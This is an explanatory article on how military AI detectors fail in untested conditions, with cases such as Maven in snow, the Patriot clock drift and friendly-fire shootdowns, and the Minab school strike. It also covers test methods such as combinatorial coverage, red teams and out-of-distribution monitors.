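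However, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) offers separate evidence that weather affects performance. It draws on interviews with members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop the Maven Smart System. Soldiers there noticed that the algorithms got worse as the weather shifted. They said the software still worked and the developers were able to improve it quickly, so the effect in this case was milder than the collapse in Ukraine.

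### Did anyone plan for snow?

It is hard to say whether Maven's developers had the wrong data or the army used Maven in the wrong place. The memo that launched the project defined it narrowly, as help with drone video. If that was its purpose, desert footage suited the foreseen use, and a war in Ukraine was outside it. But Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who approved the project, was worried mainly about China, and Manson reports that its founders had targeting in mind from the start. If the real purpose was a war against a major power, the desert footage misrepresented the foreseen use even then.

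Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven until late 2021, pushed the military to use barely tested systems in real wars, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026). He argued that fielding them before they were reliable was the only way to improve them and to build users' skill and trust.

The war in Ukraine supports part of his argument. No one could have photographed the Russian column before it formed, and the algorithms improved once real images of it existed. But snow in February and tanks without turrets were both foreseeable. A week of testing at a snowy training area and a few pictures of wrecked tanks would have exposed the algorithms' weaknesses in handling them.

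Learning in the field also takes time, and Manson points out that an army relying on AI for speed may need it most in the opening days of a war. The analysts in Somalia could switch the software off, but they could not have done that with an attacking munition.

### Opponents who change their appearance

In the Maven cases, most of the difference was in the surroundings and equipment. People can also change how they look or move because they know a detector is there.

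A detector from DARPA, the US military research agency, trained on Marines for a week, according to WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), an article about Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. On the last day the engineers put it in the open and challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. Eight Marines got past it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two crept up under a cardboard box. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* adds that another stripped a fir tree and walked along disguised as one. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* identifies the programme as Squad X, which DARPA set up to make squads more aware of their surroundings.

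The detector had learned to recognise people walking, and its training data included no one somersaulting as the Marines did, so the data are a likely cause of the failure. The box is a harder problem because it hides nearly all the features that identify a person. A guard would still be suspicious of a box that crossed the road. To match him, the detector would need to learn to report objects that move when they shouldn't, and footage of ordinary walking would not teach it that.

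All three accounts come from Scharre's book, which relies on the recollection of a man HotHardware could identify only as "Phil". None reports how well the detector performed on the earlier days, so it is impossible to say how far its performance fell. Soldiers under fire are also unlikely to somersault for 300 metres. The box is a more realistic threat, because it costs almost nothing and the Marines needed no knowledge of the software to think of it.

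Automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets in Ukraine because they are all camouflaged, Ihor Matviyuk told Military Times in 2026. Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. He thought automatic targeting was effective in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike with a human operator to protect civilians.

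The admission is more believable because a manufacturer has little reason to understate its product's performance. But Matviyuk gave no counts, and "targets" could mean every vehicle in the area or only those that an operator had already found. He also didn't compare the software with a person looking at the same video, so the cause might be the training data, or too little of the vehicle might be visible. If the software finds 45 of 100 hidden vehicles and an experienced operator finds 50, the nets account for most of the misses, and more training data would help little. If the operator finds 90, the software is missing visible clues that it could probably learn.

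Much of what people call AI targeting in Ukraine also involves an easier task than finding targets. Scharre, who met Ukrainian drone developers in 2024, said in a talk that September, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, that pilots still flew most drones remotely. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which an operator guides several drones to the area and identifies the targets, and software takes over for the final attack. Software can follow and hit a vehicle chosen by a person without being able to find it on its own. Hits by such drones are therefore weak evidence that automatic detection works despite nets and screens.

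### A clock that ran for too long

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a small arithmetic error that had become very large because of two changes in how the system was used.

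Engineers designed the Patriot system for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They expected a battery to operate for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in one place, and their targets were Scud missiles flying at about Mach 5.

Patriot's radar follows a target by predicting where it will be next and processing echoes only from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the target's speed and the system's clock. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted this count to seconds using 24 binary digits. A tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second with each tick. After an hour, or 36,000 ticks, the error was 0.0034 seconds, and it kept growing until somebody restarted the system.

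The range gate shifts by the clock error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO calculated this shift for a Scud. The last column below gives the shift for an aircraft at Mach 2, or about 670 metres a second, with the same clock errors.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift for a Scud (metres) | Shift for a Mach 2 aircraft (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2 |
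| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 46 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 230 |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud after its range gate had shifted by half the gate's width, which took about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. Under the conditions planners had foreseen, a Mach 2 aircraft and four hours of running, the shift would have been about 9 metres. Testers who kept to those conditions could have found the error only if they had looked for a very small drift.

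The army received a warning on 11 February, when data Israel had recorded from its own Patriots showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. US commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Army officials considered the Israeli experience unusual because they assumed other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more, but they corrected the software and released it on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a length. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

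GAO's evidence is much stronger than anything available on Maven. Its investigators examined the program's code, repeated the key calculations and took part in a simulation. They found a programming error that causes failures only in a particular kind of use. Once engineers understood the error, the army could correct it because the faulty step was written in the code. When a trained detector fails in snow, engineers have no such line of code to repair.

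### Friendly aircraft in a missile war

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, otherwise judged Patriot's performance a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or casualties.

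The board concluded that Patriot's operating method suited a heavy missile attack. The system was largely automatic, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or by the board's estimate roughly 4,000 for each enemy missile.

With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate causes deaths. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The board notes that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation was probably far lower. Yet two of the eleven engagements the board describes (nine against missiles and two against aircraft), or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. This is the effect of rare targets described earlier, though Patriot was not trained on data.

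The British inquiry into one of the losses shows that hand-written rules can suit a war as badly as training data can. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot's criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought narrower criteria based on what Iraq was known to have would have been better.

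Broad criteria make sense for a system that might have to fight anyone. The designers had in effect optimised for not missing a missile and accepted more false alarms, which became a greater problem with every friendly aircraft in the sky. The crew's training had the same bias. It covered generic threats but neglected both the threats specific to Iraq and how to recognise false alarms.

A person approved the launch. The crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to fire early and had little information with which to question Patriot's classification. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler signal, and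 its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry listed all of these as contributory factors, along with the airspace procedures, so the broad criteria alone do not explain the deaths.

This failure was also foreseeable. Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. An army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that exercises and tests in the region had positively identified too few aircraft. The Defense Science Board had seen the same weakness in many training exercises and was puzzled that fixing it properly had never won enough support. In this case the tests did represent the field in the respect that mattered, but the army went to war without fixing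 the weakness they had revealed.

### The school in Minab

Published accounts of the attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab do not attribute it to a badly trained model, although it often comes up in discussions of faulty military AI. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more.

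Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in March, in *U.S. at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says*, that officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labelled the school as a military target. The site had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

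The wrong label was in a database of targets, not in a training set. Even a system that recognised every building perfectly could have helped only if somebody had given it recent images and asked it to check. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note went into a separate system and never reached the main targeting database.

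Opinions differ on what part AI played. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* reports that in March officials were examining whether AI tools had contributed, and that a geographer at Newcastle University said he could not rule out a system having mistaken the school for a military target. Arquilla writes that people blamed the AI's use of old data, which nobody had checked against the latest satellite images. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, thought the missiles had simply gone to the coordinates they were given. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were at fault.

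The later accounts suggest that the software played a more indirect role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Both statements can be true. If staff believed that Maven checked the age of its data and it did not, they misunderstood what its output meant, though Maven could still have worked exactly as its makers intended. UNIDIR calls this kind of misunderstanding interpretation bias.

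Other safeguards had weakened. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the pace had left less time to check them. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had reduced much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and none of their members had reviewed the site.

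These details come from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress had demanded the findings, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence. By September, the officials described the main investigation as nearly complete, while a Pentagon spokesperson said it was continuing. That month, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

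A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that the system has already found some. If that account is right, staff at Central Command had been relying on a check that Maven did not have until after the strike.

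## How can testers find the gap before a system is fielded?

Tests could have exposed Maven's weakness in snow only if they had included snow. Testers therefore need a written statement of the foreseen use before they choose images. "Detects armoured vehicles in all conditions" is too vague to test. For the imagined drone detector, a better statement would say that the army will use it from October to April, over the farmland, woodland and towns of the northern province, in clear weather, fog and snow. It would name the cameras, flying heights and vehicles to find. It would also describe the civilians, such as farmers on tractors and families fleeing in convoys, and an opponent whose crews park under trees, hang nets and put out decoys.

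Each part of the statement becomes a test factor with a short list of values. Weather might be clear, fog or snow. Height is continuous, so testers divide it into bands. "Civilians present" might become none, a few vehicles or a crowded road. Testers also remove combinations that can't occur, but they should do this reluctantly, because a planner thinking of the Middle East might have removed snow.

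The statement also settles the earlier dispute about the rural tool that failed in a city. If it includes the province's city, the developers must give the army city data, and if it doesn't, the commander knows that nobody has promised the tool will work there.

### Comparing the list with the data

To find out whether the data match the list, a tester needs records showing when and where each image was taken, with which sensor, from what angle and in what weather, and which rules were used to label it. The tester can then find gaps mostly by counting. Without these records, someone has to look through 50,000 frames and guess the conditions in each, such as whether haze was fog. If a third of the frames have no weather recorded, it is safest to leave them out of the count.

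The Pentagon's test manual has a format for such records, the data card. But in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) points out that no binding standard sets how a data card is structured or which labelling conventions it enforces. Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, thinks standard cards would help more than any other single change to how the services share data. Currently, one service may have to reformat its test data before it can check another's model. Reformatting can also hide differences in how the datasets are labelled. If only one dataset counts wrecks as armoured vehicles, a detector trained on one and tested on the other can lose points for classifying wrecks as its training data did.

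### Counting combinations

Testers need to check combinations of factors as well as each factor separately. A detector may cope with snow on open ground and with woodland in summer but fail in snowy woodland. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point to accidents in which several conditions coincided, including one where a camera failed to recognise a white truck. The established method for flight software is to check that tests have exercised every decision in the code. Kuhn and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over to neural networks, because a network's behaviour depends on its inputs in a way that its code doesn't show.

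Combinatorial coverage measures the inputs instead. Suppose the detector's list has four factors:

- terrain: grassland, woodland or town
- weather: clear, fog or snow
- viewing angle: steep or shallow
- concealment: none or nets

Terrain, weather, angle and concealment give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 full combinations. Taken two at a time, their conditions give 37 pairs: 9 for terrain and weather, 4 for angle and concealment, and 6 for each of the other four pairings.

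If the data contain everything except snow, 12 of the 36 full combinations are missing. So are 7 of the 37 pairs, namely snow with each of three terrains, two angles and two kinds of concealment. Coverage is therefore 67 per cent for full combinations and 81 per cent for pairs. In general, for combinations of t factors, coverage is

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in the data.

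Pairs are popular because a few tests can cover all of them. Nine flights are enough here:

| | Clear | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland | steep, no nets | shallow, nets | steep, nets |
| Woodland | shallow, nets | steep, no nets | steep, nets |
| Town | steep, nets | steep, nets | shallow, no nets |

These nine flights include all 37 pairs of conditions but only a quarter of the full combinations. A detector that fails only on shallow views of snowy woodland would pass all nine flights.

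Counting pairs instead of full combinations can also make a dataset look better than it is. The June shoot described earlier covered 5 of 480 full combinations, or about 1 per cent. The same footage covered 26 of 127 pairs, or about 20 per cent. Testers who report a coverage figure should therefore state how many factors they combined.

Including the label as a factor helps reveal shortcuts. If ten vehicles each stand on their own patch of grass, the data contain only ten of the 100 possible pairs of vehicle and patch. MSTAR has roughly this problem, and a tester could have found it by counting the pairs, if somebody had recorded where each vehicle stood.

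### Aircraft in two halves of California

Testers usually want to compare two datasets, such as the training data and a sample from the field. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), at Virginia Tech and the US standards institute NIST, proposed a measure for this called set-difference coverage:

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|.

Here S is the source, usually the training data, and T is the target. The measure is the share of the target's combinations that are missing from the source. If the field contains all 37 pairs and the training data lack snow, the result is 7/37, or 19 per cent. If the source and target are swapped, the result is zero, because every pair in the training data also occurs in the field.

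The main example in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* used small satellite images, some of which contained an aircraft. One set had 21,151 images from Southern California, and the other had 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the larger southern set lost accuracy on the northern images, while a model trained on the northern set lost none on the southern ones.

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, described each image by 12 properties of its colour and brightness, sorted each property into three bands, and paired every band with the label "plane" or "no plane", giving 72 possible pairs (12 × 3 × 2). The southern set contained 60 of them and the northern set 67. Only one of the southern pairs was missing from the northern set, but eight of the northern pairs were missing from the southern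 set, even though it had plenty of images. All eight involved aircraft, either in dark images or in images with strongly varying colours or brightness.

The researchers then moved a few northern images into the training data. They chose images with combinations missing from the south, now using five properties instead of two, and compared them with the same number of randomly chosen images.

| Northern images used in training | Accuracy on northern test images (%) |
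|---|---|
| None | 93 |
| 146 chosen for missing combinations that include the label | 96 |
| 146 chosen at random | 95 |
| 157 chosen for any missing combination | 97 |
| 157 chosen at random | 95 |
| 80 per cent of the northern set, used to retrain one layer | 98 |

Adding about 150 well-chosen images to the training set seems to have achieved most of what adding thousands did. But the researchers took these unusual images out of the test set to use them in training. If the southern model had misclassified all 146, removing them would by itself have raised its accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points. That could explain the whole one-point advantage over random choice, and more than half of the two-point advantage. A separate northern test set, fixed before anyone chose the training images, would have avoided this problem.

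The counts correctly indicate which direction of transfer was harder, but with only one pair of datasets, a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

### Covered does not mean safe

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) put the measure to a harder test in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how much ink it had, and which of 25 regions it fell into when a second network compressed it to a few numbers.

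Accuracy fell from 95 per cent at 15 degrees of rotation to 17 per cent at 90. Over the same range, the share of combinations in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose steadily from 4 to 28 per cent, which the researchers present as evidence that error rises as coverage falls. But a tester would normally calculate the reverse, the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. That figure stayed between 5 and 10 per cent throughout, so a tester relying on it would not have foreseen the fall in accuracy.

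The measure worked better for sorting individual images. At 45 degrees, the network recognised 49 per cent of images whose combinations all appeared in the training data and 18 per cent of the rest. Coverage can therefore help a tester pick out difficult cases, but covered images can be difficult too. At 90 degrees, the network recognised only 21 per cent of them.

One reason is that a combination counts as covered after a single example. This makes sense for ordinary software, where one occurrence is enough to trigger a fault, but a learning system usually needs many examples to learn from. If the detector's data lack snow, adding one overhead frame of a netted tank in snowy woodland supplies three of the seven missing pairs.

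Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often each combination appears. In a pilot study with several older types of algorithm, an uneven mix sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it. Standard measures of which features matter most did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it.

Training on more snowy images doesn't always improve results. *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (2025) describes an experiment on RarePlanes, a set of satellite images of aircraft. The researchers trained models on 90 snowy images and 10 without snow, or the reverse, and tested them on 1,000 held-out images. Over 100 repetitions of each, the models trained mostly on snow-free images generally did better. If few of the 1,000 test images showed snow, handling snow badly would have barely lowered a model's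 score. An army preparing for winter should repeat the comparison with a winter test set.

### Changing one thing at a time

Counting shows which conditions are missing, but not which of them matter. To find that out, testers can run a designed experiment, in which they vary the factors according to a plan that lets them separate the effects. In General Simpson's missile example, the changes followed no such plan, so nobody could tell which of them had caused the failure.

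The nine flights above are a small designed experiment. Each kind of weather is flown once over each terrain, and two of its three flights have a steep view and two have nets. A tester can therefore compare the average result in snow with the average in clear weather without terrain, angle or nets distorting the comparison. Nine flights are too few to show whether snow does more harm in woodland than in a town.

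Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in a talk with the same title as the digit study, applied this approach to RarePlanes by leaving certain conditions out of the training data and comparing results on images with and without those conditions. They tested five factors with three measures of performance, which gives 15 comparisons. One or two of these might look significant by luck, so a cautious reader would want a p-value (the chance of so large a difference if the factor had no effect) below about 0.05/15, or 0.003. The type of natural environment and the hour of the day met this threshold on all three measures. Image resolution and season did not, although the p-value for resolution was below the usual 0.05 each time. The satellite's viewing angle showed no clear effect.

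Viewing angle still belongs on the detector's test list, because it had a large effect in the radar experiments and a low-flying drone sees a wider range of views than a satellite. A commander also can't tell from the p-values how many aircraft the model would miss. Designed experiments work best when testers run them on the sensor and targets in question and report the size of each effect.

### Whose images, and which score?

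Developers who see the test images can tune a system to them, even without meaning to. Under the Pentagon's manual, test data should therefore be independent of the contractor's. NIST applies the same principle in AITE, its new civilian testing programme, where volunteers submit models for testing on data that NIST keeps hidden, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists one test with 3,000 trials on recognising public-safety events in images.

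Hidden test data protect against tuning and memorisation, but they can still fail to represent the conditions in which the system will be used. If the army's own testers film a new set of tanks on the same training range in June, the footage will be independent of the contractor but will still contain no snow.

Testers can partly find the gap by scoring a system separately on places that appear in its training data and places that don't. IQT, a technology investor that serves US intelligence agencies, did this for aircraft detection in *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2 Dataset Size Requirements and Geographic Insights*. Of the 75 test locations, 30 also appeared in the training data, on different days, and 45 did not. A large difference between such scores suggests that a system has partly learned the places. A small difference is some evidence that it will work at new airports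 of a similar kind, but little evidence of how it will perform on a snow-covered road.

Testers should also break scores down by condition and report the worst, because an average can hide a bad result in snow. However, when there are many small groups, the worst score can be low by chance. If testers spread 1,000 frames over 36 combinations of conditions, each gets about 28. Even if the detector found 90 per cent of vehicles in every combination, there would be about an 87 per cent chance that the worst one showed less than 80 per cent. Testers can check by collecting new frames for the worst few combinations and testing those again, since a second poor result is unlikely to be due to chance.

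### Editing the picture

Masking tests whether a detector depends on the background. To test a tank detector, testers cover the tank in each image with a patch of nearby ground and run the detector again. If it still reports a tank in 60 of 200 images, something other than the tank is producing those reports. Testers can also keep the tank and change the background, pasting the same tank onto a road, a field and a snowdrift. Lanus, Lee and Freeman give the example of an aircraft detector that relies on runways and so misses an aircraft when snow hides the runway.

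Using the background is sometimes reasonable, since a human analyst also looks for fresh tracks leading into a wood. Masking shows that the detector uses such a clue, but testers have to judge whether the clue will be reliable in the field. The patch used for masking can also mislead testers, because a visible edge around it may confuse the detector or even look like a vehicle, so they should try several kinds of patch.

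In a perturbation test, testers alter an image in small, controlled steps, for example by adding haze or blur. Because the correct label stays the same, one labelled frame can provide dozens of tests. The results show how quickly performance falls and at what point the detector becomes useless. They can also expose differences between two detectors with equal scores on clean images, as D'Amour and colleagues found with pixelated pictures.

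An artificial change to an image tests a detector only against the effects the programmer included. White dots added to a June image of a tank to imitate snow don't cover the tracks, hide the lower hull or make the warm engine stand out to an infrared camera. If the detector fails on the dots, testers have found a weakness worth checking, but they still need images of real snow if it passes.

### Checking the simulator

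A simulator can produce the rare combinations cheaply, but its results are useful only if the detector behaves similarly on simulated and real images. To check this, testers might fly six of the nine flights, recreate them in the simulator with the same positions and light, and compare the detector's results condition by condition.

Testers should compare individual errors as well as totals. If the detector finds 85 per cent of vehicles in both versions but misses tanks under trees in one and tanks on roads in the other, the matching totals are a coincidence.

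Small live trials make this comparison imprecise. Suppose the detector finds the tank in 34 of 40 live passes (85 per cent) and in the same share of thousands of simulated ones. The true live rate could still plausibly be anywhere between about 71 and 93 per cent. Narrowing the margin to three points either way would take over 500 live passes. A match in grassland and fog is also only weak evidence that the simulated snow is realistic, because snow depends on different parts of the program.

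### Testers who play the enemy

The tests described so far treat conditions as fixed, but an opponent will look for the conditions in which the detector does worst. Testers can imitate this by assigning a team to defeat the detector and letting the team try again after seeing each result. Soldiers repeating the same scripted approach would not have discovered that a cardboard box could fool the DARPA detector.

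The detection rate on the last day is more informative than the average over all the days, because it shows how well the system performs once the team has learned how to fool it. Testers should also record the time, equipment and access each trick required, because a disguise that takes ten minutes and a tarpaulin is a greater concern than one that needs a laboratory and a copy of the software.

The coverage counts can help such a team choose where to attack by showing which combinations are missing. Lanus, Lee and Freeman suggest that a real adversary could use the same information to plan data poisoning. An army therefore has a reason to keep its list of gaps secret, though the soldiers who use the detector need to know what is on it.

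If the team fails to defeat the detector, how reassuring that is depends on how much effort the team put in. Ten people trying for a week can't rule out a method that an enemy could find in a year.

### The Pentagon's open tools

Much of this work involves repetitive calculation, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) pays for software to do it through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Kitware, one of the companies that make the software, says in *CDAO JATIC* that programmes previously built their own tools, with little guarantee that these would work together. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists Kitware's tools alongside IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which generates attacks on models, and software from several other developers.

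The programme still seems to be active. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page listed it in July 2026, and DataEval (2026), the programme's open-source library for examining image datasets, reached version 1.1.0 on 23 August. DataEval can flag blurred images and likely labelling errors, compare operational images with training images, and show whether a recorded condition such as weather is unevenly represented. It also finds near-duplicates, which its developers warn inflate scores and lead a model to fit repeated collection events. This check would suit ATRNet-STAR, which has four pictures of each view.

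Testers have to be careful with the word "coverage", because it can refer to different measures. In OpenTeams' *dataeval Bias Tutorial*, it refers to whether an image has enough similar images in the same dataset. The detector's June footage might score very well on this measure, because every frame of grassland resembles hundreds of others. A combinatorial count would show that snow was missing, provided that snow was on the list of conditions to check. The DataEval change log for version 1.1.0 includes new evaluators of representation and coverage, which analyse labels as well as image similarity.

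According to DataEval's guide for test engineers, the library does not address robustness, either to attacks or to natural changes. For natural changes, Kitware offers the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which uses sensor models to alter images realistically. Another Kitware toolkit maps the image regions that most affect a model's output, which helps with the masking question. OpenTeams has put both toolkits and DataEval behind a single interface.

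Most public information about the tools comes from the people who make or fund them. It is good evidence of what the software calculates, but not of how many field failures it would prevent. To use the tools, someone still has to supply the statement of foreseen use and the winter images.

### The factor that nobody listed

One objection is that testers can only test factors they have thought of, and the digit experiment supports it. When the researchers left out the factor based on compressed images, the link between coverage and error disappeared, because the remaining factors, the amount of ink and the closed loops, hardly change when a digit is rotated. A tester using only those two factors could have produced a neat table that showed no sign of the problem.

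In the same experiment, the second network grouped images by general appearance, and its groups changed when the digits were rotated, even though nobody had entered "rotation" as a factor. This suggests that testers can find part of the gap by comparing a sample of field images with the training data and examining whatever stands out, even if they have no name for it. This method requires field images, which may not exist before a war.

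Many military failures have involved conditions that were easy to name, such as snow in February. A list of conditions reviewed by a tank driver, a meteorologist and someone who has lived in the area would probably include more of these than one written by the developers alone. The list will still be incomplete, and a high coverage figure may make people forget that.

Live trials help because they expose the system to conditions that nobody chose to include. Dust settles on the lens, the video link drops frames, a farmer burns stubble beside the road, or a tired operator stops checking the system's output. Testers can make such surprises more likely by leaving parts of the trial unscripted and holding it somewhere the developers have never filmed. Live trials also let testers watch the whole system in use, including users who may misunderstand what it shows them.

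Live test passes are few and expensive. Even if forty passes were independent and none failed, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A trial needs vehicles, crews, airspace and the right weather, so a programme that needs to test in snow may have to wait until winter. Safety rules exclude live fire and real civilians, and rivals' satellites may photograph the new camouflage.

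Funding for independent testing in the United States may also be shrinking. The Department of War's (formerly Defense) *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists $336 million for "Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense" in 2026 and a request of $112 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds. Total spending on research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion. The armed services also fund trials from their own budgets, so the number of trials need not fall by as much.

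## What can be done about conditions that no test covered?

Even a well-funded test programme leaves some conditions out, so every army will at some point use its detector in conditions that nobody tested. An army can add a monitor that flags unfamiliar scenes, restrict where the detector operates, retrain it on footage from the war, or have a person check its output.

### Flagging unfamiliar scenes

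Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs that are unlike a system's training data. A monitor runs alongside the system and rates how unfamiliar each frame is. If the rating passes a threshold, an analyst looks at the frame, or the munition holds its attack.

A simple score-based method uses the detector's own output. Suppose the detector also names the type of vehicle, and computes a number sᵢ for the evidence in favour of each type. It turns these numbers into probabilities with the formula

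pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ).

For a tank on the June range, the evidence for tank, troop carrier and lorry might be 5, 1 and 0, which gives "tank" a probability of 0.98. For a netted tank in snow it might be 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and the highest probability is then only 0.40. A monitor that flags any frame whose highest probability is below 0.7 would flag the second one. This check needs almost no extra computation, because the detector already computes the probabilities, but it misses any wrong answer that has a high probability, such as the metal barn that scored 0.998 in an earlier example.

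Before a network gives its answer, it reduces the image to a list of numbers called features. In a distance-based method, engineers store the features of the training images and measure how far each new frame lies from the nearest one. With two features, three training tanks might lie at (2, 3), (2.4, 3.1) and (2.2, 2.6), and the barn at (6, 3.4). The barn's nearest neighbour is the second tank, at a distance of √(3.6² + 0.3²), or about 3.6. If 95 per cent of held-out June frames lie within 0.8 of a training frame, the engineers can set the threshold at that distance, and the monitor will flag the barn despite its high score.

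However, the network learned features for telling apart the vehicles in its training data. If that data contained no inflatable decoys, a decoy may have nearly the same features as a tank, in which case the monitor will not flag it.

Suppose now that 20 per cent of 1,000 scenes are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 80 per cent of the unfamiliar scenes and 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
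|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | 160 | 40 |
| Familiar scenes | 40 | 760 |

Of the 800 unflagged scenes, 40 (5 per cent) are still unfamiliar. If the detector gets 4 per cent of familiar scenes and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones wrong, its error rate is 11.2 per cent over all 1,000 scenes and 5.8 per cent over the unflagged ones. The monitor therefore roughly halves the error rate on the scenes left to the detector, but the army has to handle the other fifth of the scenes some other way.

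In winter, 70 per cent of scenes might be unfamiliar. The same monitor would flag 575 of every 1,000 scenes, and a third of the unflagged ones would be unfamiliar. The error rate on unflagged scenes would be about 16 per cent, lower than the 29 per cent without a monitor but twice what the team measured in its tests. Analysts would also have to examine more than half of all scenes themselves, and somebody would soon suggest loosening the threshold to reduce that workload.

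The monitor flagged 5 per cent of scenes on the test range and now flags 57.5 per cent. A headquarters can notice this jump on the first day, without any confirmed labels, and stop relying on the detector. This may be the best use of such a monitor.

All of this depends on the 80 per cent figure, which testers can measure only on unfamiliar scenes they have collected. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of scenes with snow or fog might flag 30 per cent of scenes with decoys. If the unfamiliar fifth of the scenes all contained decoys, about 16 per cent of the unflagged scenes would be unfamiliar, rather than 5 per cent.

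Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign reader for European cars to show that "unfamiliar" covers several problems. A Chinese sign is outside the domain the engineers designed for. A rare European sign is within that domain, but the training data contain too few pictures of it. The network may also have failed to learn another European sign because of how the engineers set up the training. A distance-based monitor has a fair chance of catching the Chinese sign, but it can easily miss the last sign because similar pictures were in the training data. Hodge and colleagues also want developers to plan their response to an alert in advance, including the immediate action, how to judge the alert's importance and how to fix the cause.

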